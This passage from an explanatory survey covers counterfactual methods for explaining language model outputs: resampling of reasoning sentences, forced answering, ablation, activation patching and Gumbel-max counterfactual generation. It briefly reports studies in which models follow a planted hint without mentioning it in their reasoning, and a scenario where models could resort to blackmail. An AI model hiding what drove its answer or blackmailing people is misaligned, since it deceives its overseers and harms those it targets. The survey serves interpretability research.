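# Resampling compared with ablation, activation patching and other counterfactual explanations of language model outputs

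## What does it mean to explain an output by a counterfactual?

A counterfactual explanation of a language model's output identifies a factor and says that the output would have been different if that factor had been different. Researchers look for such explanations by changing part of the text the model works from, or a value inside its calculations, then running the model again and comparing the outputs.

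*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying neural networks, traces the idea of counterfactual explanation to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 he proposed that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without it. Lewis later widened this yes-or-no test to cover causes that only alter how or when something happens, and other researchers turned cause and effect into measurable quantities. Explaining language model outputs requires the measurable version because the outputs are partly random and a change usually makes an answer more or less likely without determining it.

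Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the model writes some reasoning and answers B. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models and found that reading the reasoning does not show whether the hint or the reasoning produced the answer. When a hint had flipped the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. That figure is rough, because the model used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. Still, a hint can plainly change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, so one has to remove the hint to find out what it did.

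### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer sequence back in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

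$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $w_k$ is the $k$-th of them and $w_{<k}$ stands for all those before it.

Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different texts. (Researchers can switch the randomness off by always taking the likeliest token, which they call greedy decoding.)

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgment, describes the output as one sequence of reasoning tokens followed by answer tokens. The model computes each token from everything before it, so a reasoning token, once drawn, becomes part of the input for the rest of the reasoning and the answer. Chains of thought can be long. In the main experiments of *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek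 averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens per response on hard mathematics problems.

A rollout is one continuation sampled from a given point in the text through to the final answer. A single rollout is weak evidence of which answers were likely. If a researcher draws 100 rollouts from the same point and 62 end in B, 30 in A and 8 in C, those shares are the outcome distribution at that point. Anyone who can feed text to a model and sample from it can measure this distribution without examining the model's internals, because the text so far fixes the probabilities of everything that comes next.

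### What happens inside the model

To produce the probabilities for a single next token, the model makes one forward pass through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a paper from 2026, gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

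$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head copies information from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The feed-forward term comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The DeepSeek model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers, with 40 heads in each.

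An activation is a vector of numbers that part of the model computes while processing a particular text. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and holds only the sum of the original token vector and what the layers have written so far. This makes experiments easy to carry out, since a researcher can replace one head's contribution to the sum with another. It also makes them harder to interpret, because the rest of the sum still carries information from the original text to later layers.

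### Interventions, and direct and indirect effects

A causal model is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. The professor example has three variables: the prompt, a sentence of reasoning, and the answer. The prompt influences the sentence, and both influence the answer. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and lets the variables downstream respond. Rollouts that happen to contain a certain sentence may end in B more often merely because something earlier made both the sentence and B likely. A researcher can rule out that explanation by inserting the sentence. Repeating an intervention over fresh samples gives an average effect, but doesn't show what would have happened in one particular run with the same random draws.

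The hint may change the answer by changing the reasoning sentence, or it may change the answer while the sentence stays the same. Because a language model can be run on any text, a researcher can combine a hinted prompt with reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, or an unhinted prompt with reasoning that it wrote with the hint.

| | Sentence written without the hint | Sentence written with the hint |
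|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 10% | 40% |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 30% | 90% |

The total effect of the hint is the rise in probability from 10% to 90%, or 80 points. The direct effect, which bypasses the sentence, is the 20-point rise from adding the hint while keeping the sentence written without the hint. The indirect effect, which passes through the sentence, is the 30-point rise from leaving the hint out of the prompt but swapping in the sentence it would have produced.

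The two parts, 20 and 30 points, add up to 30 points less than the total effect of 80. Pearl (2001) proved in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that the parts are sure to add up to the total in linear systems, where the strength of each influence doesn't depend on the others. Language models are not linear, and in the example the hint and the sentence reinforce each other, so the remaining 30 points belong to neither alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this remainder the interaction in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, and show that it also arises in experiments on activations. So a claim that some step "accounts for 30 of the 80 points" depends on how the researcher treated the remainder.

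The direct effect also depends on the value at which one holds the intermediate variable. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its pre-treatment level of zero, but it has one if aspirin is held at a full dose. In medicine, one also cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, whereas experimenters on language models can run all four combinations of treatment and intermediate value on the same question.

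Zaman and Srivastava did so with the whole chain of thought as the intermediate variable. They wrote $x$ and $x_h$ for the prompt without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ for the reasoning each produced, and averaged over questions:

$$\text{direct}=p(B\mid x_h,c)-p(B\mid x,c)\qquad \text{indirect}=p(B\mid x,c_h)-p(B\mid x,c)$$

With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answers and was not just a rationalization produced afterwards. The direct effect was stronger on two of the sets for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, while the indirect effect was stronger on two for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

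The causal links that affect a model's answer can differ from task to task. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the chain of thought of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with random reasoning. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. Putting a misleading opinion in the instruction lowered accuracy on addition to 82.6% but did not reduce it on multiplication. GPT-4 evidently needed its written steps to multiply but not to add. However, GPT-4 is unlikely to have written the random reasoning itself, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from the strangeness of the replacement text.

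The same terms apply when the cause is a single sentence in a long chain of thought. The sentence's total effect on the answer includes any influence it has through later sentences, while its direct effect excludes that influence.

### The four choices behind every method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining machine-learning models all simulate removing an input feature. The methods differ in how they remove the feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the feature's influence. A language model that reasons at length raises one more issue, because its early outputs become its later inputs. Any experiment on such a model involves four choices.

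A counterfactual can change a piece of text, such as a token, a sentence or a whole chain of thought, or a part of the model, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron (one number within a layer). Smaller units locate a cause more precisely but require more experiments. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. For reasoning text, Bogdan and colleagues prefer sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps.

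The choice of what replaces the original activation or text determines which question the experiment answers. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that must continue "The key" with "is" or "are". Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on "The keys" tests whether that neuron carries grammatical number, while keeping everything else about the sentence the same. Setting the activation to zero tests whether anything the neuron carries matters, whether or not it relates to number. Similarly, deleting a sentence from a text answers a different question from replacing it with another that the model might have written.

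The effect that a counterfactual measures depends on how much is rerun after the change. If a researcher removes a sentence from the middle of a chain of thought but keeps all the later sentences, the test measures only a direct effect. It misses any influence that runs through the later sentences, which may still state the removed sentence's conclusion. If the researcher instead discards everything after the change and samples it again, the later reasoning can also change, so the test measures a total effect. Bogdan and colleagues used both approaches. Their counterfactual importance score regenerates the rest of the text, while their attention-suppression test keeps the text and blocks all attention heads from attending to one sentence. A third option, forced answering, cuts off the reasoning and prompts the model to answer immediately. In experiments on activations, researchers normally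 recompute only the layers downstream of the change and stop at the next token.

**How to score the change in output.** Some researchers record only whether the answer flips. Others take the change in the probability of the correct token, or in the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect one. For whole outcome distributions a common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the outcomes of a distribution $p$, the logarithm of how much more probable each is under $p$ than under a second distribution $q$:

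$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If rollouts without a certain sentence split evenly between answers A and B, and rollouts with it split 75 to 25, the divergence of the even split from the uneven one is about 0.21 bits. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and the reverse comparison gives 0.19 bits. It also does not measure whether the answers got better or worse. The divergence is infinite when an outcome that occurs under $p$ never occurs under $q$. This can easily happen by chance with 100 rollouts, so in practice one has to smooth the counts.

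The table shows the usual form of four methods. Ablation means removing the information that a part carries. Deleting text is one kind of ablation, but the word on its own usually means removing information from activations, as it does here.

| Method | Unit changed | What replaces it | What runs again | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | A sentence of the reasoning | Another sentence drawn from the model at that point | All later text through to the answer, many times | KL divergence between outcome distributions |
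| Text deletion | A token, a sentence or the whole chain of thought | Nothing, or a filler such as an ellipsis | The answer only, with the remaining text kept | Change in the answer's probability, or whether it flips |
| Ablation | The activation of a neuron, head or layer | Zero, an average, or the activation from another input | The downstream layers, up to the next token | Change in the correct token's probability |
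| Activation patching | The activation of a neuron, head or layer | The activation from a chosen contrasting input | The downstream layers, up to the next token | Change in the gap between correct and incorrect tokens |

The rows for ablation and activation patching are nearly the same, and the boundary between them is a matter of convention. Kramár and colleagues treat setting an activation to zero as a special case of replacing it with a sample from some baseline distribution. Resampling differs more from both, because it alters nothing inside the model and all the reasoning after the resampled sentence may change too.

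### Two terms with more than one meaning

"Resampling" has two senses in this literature. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text up to some point and draw new rollouts from the model. Kramár and colleagues intervene on a component "via resampling" by overwriting its activation with one it produced on another input, without generating new text. Resample ablation is the unambiguous name for this second operation. Confusing the two leads to mistakes because resampled text is always something the model could have written at that point, while resample ablation inserts an activation from one text into a forward pass on another. Even though the activation was normal on its original text, the resulting mixture may be one that no input would produce.

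The term "counterfactual explanation" has an older meaning, from work on systems that classify or score people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a rejected loan applicant which change in the data would have led to approval, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. A computer finds this change by searching for an altered input $x'$ that produces the desired output while staying as close as possible to the original, preferably by changing only a few variables. In resampling, ablation and patching, the researcher instead chooses the change and measures how far the output moves. The smallest change that flips a decision helps an applicant decide what to do next, but it doesn't show how much every other variable mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that never mentions race is not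 evidence that race was irrelevant. They also note that in image recognition the nearest input that flips the label is often a picture with imperceptible alterations, just outside the range of real images, so the altered input has to be possible as well as close to the original.

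## How does resampling measure the effect of a reasoning step?

Researchers measure the effect of a reasoning step by having the model finish its response many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then comparing the two sets of answers. This method developed from forced answering, a test that takes less compute, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer immediately. The two tests measure different quantities, and researchers still use both.

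### Forced answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used forced answering to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is already determined. They drew 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain to zero sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If every answer, including the one given with no reasoning, matches the answer after the full chain, the written reasoning did not change the answer.

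The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Reasoning didn't necessarily improve accuracy on tasks where it changed many answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, truncating the reasoning changed more answers than on any task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

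These chains averaged four sentences, and the test treated everything after the cut as a block. *LIFT* (2025) writes the score for step $i$ as

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the reasoning steps and $a$ is the answer. The second term leaves out step $i$ and every later step as well, so a high score may owe nothing to step $i$ itself.

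Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of each sentence by interrupting a model just before and just after it with the words "Therefore, the final answer is". They drew 100 answers at each point and calculated the KL divergence between the two answer distributions, which they called forced answer importance.

This score undervalues early steps. Suppose a model writes a plan early on to check every case of a problem, which raises its chance of eventually answering correctly from 30% to 90%. If someone interrupts the model and makes it answer just before or just after it states the plan, it can only guess, because it hasn't checked any cases. The plan therefore scores close to zero. The score instead credits whichever calculation first makes the answer available, even if the model was almost certain to do that calculation once it had the plan.

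### What forced answers are good for

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) name the two quantities in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. The commitment is the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop now. Forced answering estimates this. The verdict is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct, which fresh rollouts from the same point estimate.

Forcing a model to answer immediately after a sentence can greatly overstate the sentence's effect on the answer the model would reach if it went on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small DeepSeek reasoning model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that the answer was some other number. When forced to answer immediately, the model was correct only 32% of the time. When it could go on reasoning, it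 ended with the correct answer 94% of the time, about the same as without the insertion.

Without such interference, a model that has found the right answer usually keeps it. Zhou and colleagues drew four fresh rollouts from each of 379 points where the same model first had a correct answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four rollouts kept the answer at 348 of the points.

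Forced answering is therefore still a sensible way to find out when a model settles on an answer, and several groups used it this way in 2026. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to the large models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, forced answers predicted the models' final answers accurately from the start of the reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that for 67% of forecasting questions, the answer a model gave without reasoning was also its most common answer after reasoning freely.

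Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to pin the moment down to one sentence. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whichever answer it gave. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came after 43–68% of the reasoning, depending on the task, while the largest rise for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often came after only 13–23%. The researchers discarded chains in which reasoning added less than 0.5 to the model's confidence in the correct answer, so the sample favours chains with a substantial rise somewhere.

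They describe the reasoning after the boundary as having little or no influence on the answer. Their test of this on gpt-oss-20b supports a weaker conclusion. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it and dropped the later text. But when they altered 50% of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the later text evidently has some influence, even if the answer seldom depends on it.

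The interruption can also distort the result because it is usually off-policy text, which the model wouldn't plausibly have written at that point. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may be why, in smaller models, forced answers were less accurate than classifiers that read the answer from the activations.

### Resampling at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, let the model continue instead of interrupting it. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts with one response, called the base path. At each position, they list up to ten tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They append each token to the preceding text, sample 30 continuations from the result, and use a second model to extract the final answers.

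The rollouts that begin with token $w$ at position $t$ give an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$. Averaging over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution at that position:

$$o_t=\sum_w p(x_t=w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the base path up to position $t$. The researchers plot $o_t$ along the response and use a statistical model to find sudden changes. They also compare $o_{t,w}$ for different tokens at the same position to see where the response could have gone instead. A token is a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different distribution of outcomes.

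In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, the rollouts overwhelmingly ended in the wrong answer, "Mia Sara". When the model wrote "Robin" at that point instead, the distribution of outcomes was completely different. An estimate of the model's confidence would be only about 40% at the first token but almost 100% at the last.

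Other forks were less obvious. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one sudden change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, but in none of the responses to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

A base path with no sudden change may still have had many points where a different token would have sharply changed the outcomes. Across the seven tasks, the average probability of sampling a whole response without drawing such a token was between 13% and 33%. A change counts as sharp here if it exceeds a fixed distance, roughly that between a 50–50 split and a 92–8 split.

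A curve based on 30 rollouts per token contains many false jumps. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that drawing hundreds of rollouts per token removes most of this jitter and leaves the curve smooth except at real forks.

### Resampling at every sentence

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to longer reasoning by resampling at each sentence instead of each token. To find problems with uncertain outcomes, they ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They picked ten difficult problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. They ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer, because little was left to explain.

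For a sentence $S_i$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Keep the reasoning up to but not including $S_i$, and draw 100 rollouts. Each starts with a replacement sentence $T_i$, which may or may not resemble $S_i$, and runs to a final answer. Call these answers $A'_{S_i}$.
2. Keep the reasoning up to and including $S_i$, and draw 100 rollouts. Call these answers $A_{S_i}$.
3. Compare the two outcome distributions. This gives the resampling importance:

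$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i})\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

4. Discard the rollouts from step 1 in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, and compare again. This gives the counterfactual importance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The rollouts drawn after one sentence also serve as the rollouts drawn before the next, so each additional sentence requires only 100 new ones.

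A small language model turns each of the two sentences into a vector, called an embedding. A program then computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors to estimate how similar the sentences are in meaning. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Bogdan and colleagues counted a replacement as different if the cosine was below 0.8.

Some numbers show why the filter matters. Suppose 90% of rollouts are correct when the model keeps the sentence. When it writes a replacement, 60% of the replacements repeat the same idea and lead to a correct answer 90% of the time. The other 40% take a different direction and lead to a correct answer only 50% of the time. The overall accuracy without the sentence is then

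$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.5=0.74$$

If we treat answers simply as right or wrong, the resampling importance is

$$0.74\ln\frac{0.74}{0.90}+0.26\ln\frac{0.26}{0.10}\approx0.10$$

The unit is nats, because the formula uses natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). After filtering, the comparison is between 50% and 90%:

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.90}+0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.10}\approx0.51$$

The filtered score is about five times as large for the same model and sentence. Resampling importance depends on both how likely the model was to generate something else and how much difference that would have made, whereas counterfactual importance measures only the difference when the model does generate something else.

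Both scores measure a step's total effect, so the plan to check every case in the earlier example now gets credit for the calculations it leads to. A calculation that the model was bound to carry out has low resampling importance, because the model almost always repeats the calculation when resampled from the point just before it.

### Which kinds of sentences score highest

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight categories. About a third were active computation, such as algebra or arithmetic. Another 20% were fact retrieval, 16% were plan generation, and 14% were uncertainty management, which includes backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier."

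Forced answering and resampling gave different rankings. Active computation had the highest forced answer importance, while plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than computation or fact retrieval. This fits the weakness of forced answering described above, since a calculation changes the answer the model can give right away, whereas a plan or a change of mind affects what it calculates later. The ranking by counterfactual importance also held for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

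The evidence that planning steers reasoning comes from only ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model was unsure of them. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) computed counterfactual importance for four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where they could resort to blackmail. The scores were fairly uniform across categories, and planning stood out only under a stricter measure that excludes rollouts in which the removed idea comes back later.

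Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They used a signed measure, described below, and counted how often each kind of step had a substantial effect. In correct responses from the small model Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, uncertainty management was again near the top, but so was active computation. In incorrect responses, the steps that state the final answer most often had a substantial effect. Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines rather than into sentences and didn't filter out similar replacements, so neither ranking directly tests the other. The finding on backtracking looks better supported than the one on computation.

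A reasoning step's category is a poor guide to its effect. In one response to a geometry problem, Du and colleagues compared two steps that both began by raising the possibility of an error. One had no effect on the probability of the eventual answer, while the other, which identified a sign error in a point's coordinates, increased it from about 52% to 94%.

### From one sentence to a later one

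The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects the rest of the reasoning as well as the answer. For a later sentence $F$ in the original response, Bogdan and colleagues define sentence-to-sentence importance as

$$P(F\text{ appears}\mid S_i\text{ kept})-P(F\text{ appears}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)$$

$F$ counts as appearing in a rollout if any sentence there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to $F$. The value is positive if $S_i$ makes $F$ more likely and negative if it makes $F$ less likely.

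One problem asked how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The sentence in which the model worked out a difference of 89 raised the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. That remark raised the probability of a sentence proposing to go through each step again by 32 points. Adding up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 22 points. These are also total effects, so an early sentence may influence a late one entirely through the sentences between them.

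### Advantage, a signed alternative

Because KL divergence doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt, Du and colleagues use advantage instead, a concept from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. Let the reward $r$ be 1 if a rollout ends in the answer of interest and 0 otherwise. For reasoning so far $s$ and next step $a$,

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]$$

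Advantage is the expected reward after the step minus the expected reward before it. In the worked example, where a correct answer earns the reward, the advantage is $0.90-0.74=0.16$, or 16 percentage points. Du and colleagues estimated each expected reward from 50 rollouts.

The researcher must choose which answer to reward. Rewarding the correct answer shows whether a step helped the model solve the problem. Rewarding the answer that the original response reached, right or wrong, shows what led the model to that answer. Du and colleagues call the second version self-advantage and use it for most of their analysis.

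The advantages of the steps in a response sum to its last expected reward minus its first, because the expected reward after one step is the expected reward before the next. If the model began with a 40% chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave, the self-advantages of all its steps total 60 percentage points. The sum of a response's KL scores has no such simple meaning.

The table shows how the two measures can disagree about five hypothetical steps. The reward is for a correct answer, and KL is in nats.

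| Outcomes before the step | Outcomes after the step | KL divergence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 90% correct | 0.51 | +40 points |
| 50% correct | 10% correct | 0.51 | −40 points |
| 50% correct | 59% correct | 0.02 | +9 points |
| 90% correct | 99% correct | 0.14 | +9 points |
| 50% correct, 40% wrong answer X, 10% wrong answer Y | 50% correct, 10% X, 40% Y | 0.42 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in direction and have the same KL. The next two have equal advantages, but KL is almost nine times larger when the step nearly eliminates the remaining errors. In the last row, a large KL comes entirely from movement between wrong answers. Du and colleagues regard this as a defect of KL, because the movement may be irrelevant to the question. But the movement is relevant to why the model answered Y, and the same step has an advantage of +30 points if Y is the rewarded answer.

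When a decision has only two outcomes, the signed difference in the probability of one outcome fully describes the change. Macar and colleagues used this measure to study how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" over groups of similar sentences. The common kinds of sentence that pushed strongly towards "no" included statements that the candidate was overqualified. This design can measure the average effect of a recurring kind of sentence, though one resample is too few to score an individual sentence.

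Advantage, like unfiltered resampling importance, compares a step with what the model would do on average, including the times when it makes the same move again. In the worked example, replacements that differ from the original step are 40 points worse and occur 40% of the time, so the advantage is 16 points. If they occurred only 1% of the time, the advantage would be 0.4 points.

Du and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe a capable model that evaluates a logical expression and gets the right answer when resampled from any step. Working out one part of the expression may be logically necessary, and a materially different sentence there might have led to a wrong answer. The step still has an advantage of zero, which they consider correct because the step doesn't change what one should predict about the outcome. Testing whether the answer depended on the step means comparing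 it with materially different sentences, which requires the filter.

### What the filter assumes

The filter's threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements in Bogdan and colleagues' data, so about half of the replacements count as different no matter how varied or repetitive the model's writing is. Macar and colleagues also used the median as their cutoff but computed similarity with a different embedding model, so scores from the two studies may be on slightly different scales.

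Sentences with similar embeddings can also play different roles in an argument. "So x = 4" and "So x = 5" are nearly identical, so the filter may discard the second as a repetition of the first even though the digit decides the answer. It can also treat two sentences as different when they make the same point in different words. The first mistake is most likely in calculations, so the low counterfactual importance measured for computation calls for caution.

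A more basic difficulty is that some sentences have few alternatives. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, resampling often replaced plans and expressions of uncertainty with something different, but did so less often for computations. If 97 of 100 replacements repeat the original, the filtered distribution is based on only three rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ. Du and colleagues raise the same objection and give it as a reason to prefer advantage. Advantage avoids this noise by including the repetitions in its average, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote something different.

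Every rollout in the comparison starts from exactly the same text, so choosing rollouts by their first sentence doesn't bring back the confounding from the previous section, where something earlier makes both a sentence and an answer likely. The random draw determines which replacement the model writes, so selecting the rollouts whose replacement differs from the original sentence is equivalent to inserting those replacements in proportion to how often the model would write them.

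Those proportions affect what the score means. Suppose a model can solve a problem with algebra or with a diagram, and either plan works 90% of the time. If the model always uses the diagram when it doesn't write the algebraic plan, the sentence stating that plan has a counterfactual importance of zero, even though a model with no plan at all might fail. If the model usually makes a bad guess instead, the same sentence scores highly. Counterfactual importance compares a sentence with the different things this model tends to write in its place, so the same sentence could score differently for a model that tends to write other alternatives.

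The filter also checks only the replacement, but the model may write the removed idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues devised two further measures to address this. Resilience counts how many times one must resample an idea away before it stops reappearing. Counterfactual++ importance uses only rollouts in which the idea stays absent.

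## Does resampling show what would have happened in this particular run?

Resampling shows what a model tends to do after a step changes, but not what it would have done in this particular run. The run depended on one series of random draws, and resampling replaces every draw from the changed step onwards. In 2024, two research groups found a way to keep the original draws, but the answers depend on an assumption that sampling from the model cannot test.

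### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes questions about what happens if someone acts from those about what would have happened if they had acted differently. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an intervention, and a controlled experiment can answer it. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about a counterfactual in the strict sense, which changes one thing about a past event and keeps the chance events that accompanied it. Experiments on patients can't answer this, because nobody can rerun the same headache without the drug. By this standard, the previous section's counterfactual importance score measures the effect of an intervention, despite its name.

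Computing a strict counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction infers the chance events from what happened, action makes the change, and prediction computes the result using those events. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that without abduction, the procedure answers an interventional question rather than a counterfactual one. Ordinary resampling skips abduction. The text before the changed step preserves the results of the earlier draws, but resampling ignores how the original run continued.

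Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a model output that gives blue, "the color of the sea", as the model's favourite colour. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and resamples the rest, the new ending may be a thank-you for asking, followed by the same question to the user. Resampling may also produce that ending if "blue" stays in place, so the ending is no evidence that the colour mattered. If the person changes the word but reuses the original random draws, the output instead continues by describing purple as the colour of lavender.

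### Separating scores from noise

Keeping the draws requires a sampler whose randomness is separate from the model's calculations. A language model gives every possible next token $v$ a score $\ell_v$, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. The Gumbel-max trick adds an independent random number $g_v$ to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$w=\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+g_v),\qquad P(g_v\le x)=e^{-e^{-x}}$$

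The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which the second formula defines. This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the model determine the whole text.

Suppose an intervention raises the probability of token A from 60% to 80% and lowers that of token B from 40% to 20%. With two tokens, only the difference in noise, $d=g_B-g_A$, matters. Before the intervention, the sampler picks A if $d$ is below $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Afterwards, it picks A if $d$ is below $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. If the original run produced A, $d$ was below 0.41, so it is also below 1.39 and the output is still A. If the original run produced B, $d$ was above 0.41. This happens 40% of the time, and $d$ is above 1.39 20% of the time, so the output is still B in half of those cases.

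| Token in the original run | Share of runs | Result with the original noise | Result with a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | A for certain | A 80%, B 20% |
| B | 40% | A 50%, B 50% | A 80%, B 20% |

Averaged over all runs, reusing the original noise gives A in $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=80\%$ of cases, the same as a fresh draw. Strict counterfactuals give each run its own effect, and these effects average to the intervention's overall effect. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used this property in a simulation of sepsis treatment to find the patients for whom a different treatment policy would have mattered most.

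The two approaches differ greatly for a single run. With the original noise, the token changes in 20% of runs, all because of the intervention. With a fresh draw, it changes in 44%, but it would change in 48% of runs even if the intervention did nothing and left the probabilities at 60% and 40%.

### Recovering the noise behind a text

Chatzi and colleagues built a Gumbel-max sampler that stores the state of the random number generator at every token. The sampler needs these states because the model receives the edited beginning of the text as input. If the sampler only reused the original seed, the generator would use its first random numbers on a token in the middle of the response.

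Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, showed how to infer the noise from a finished text when nobody stored it:

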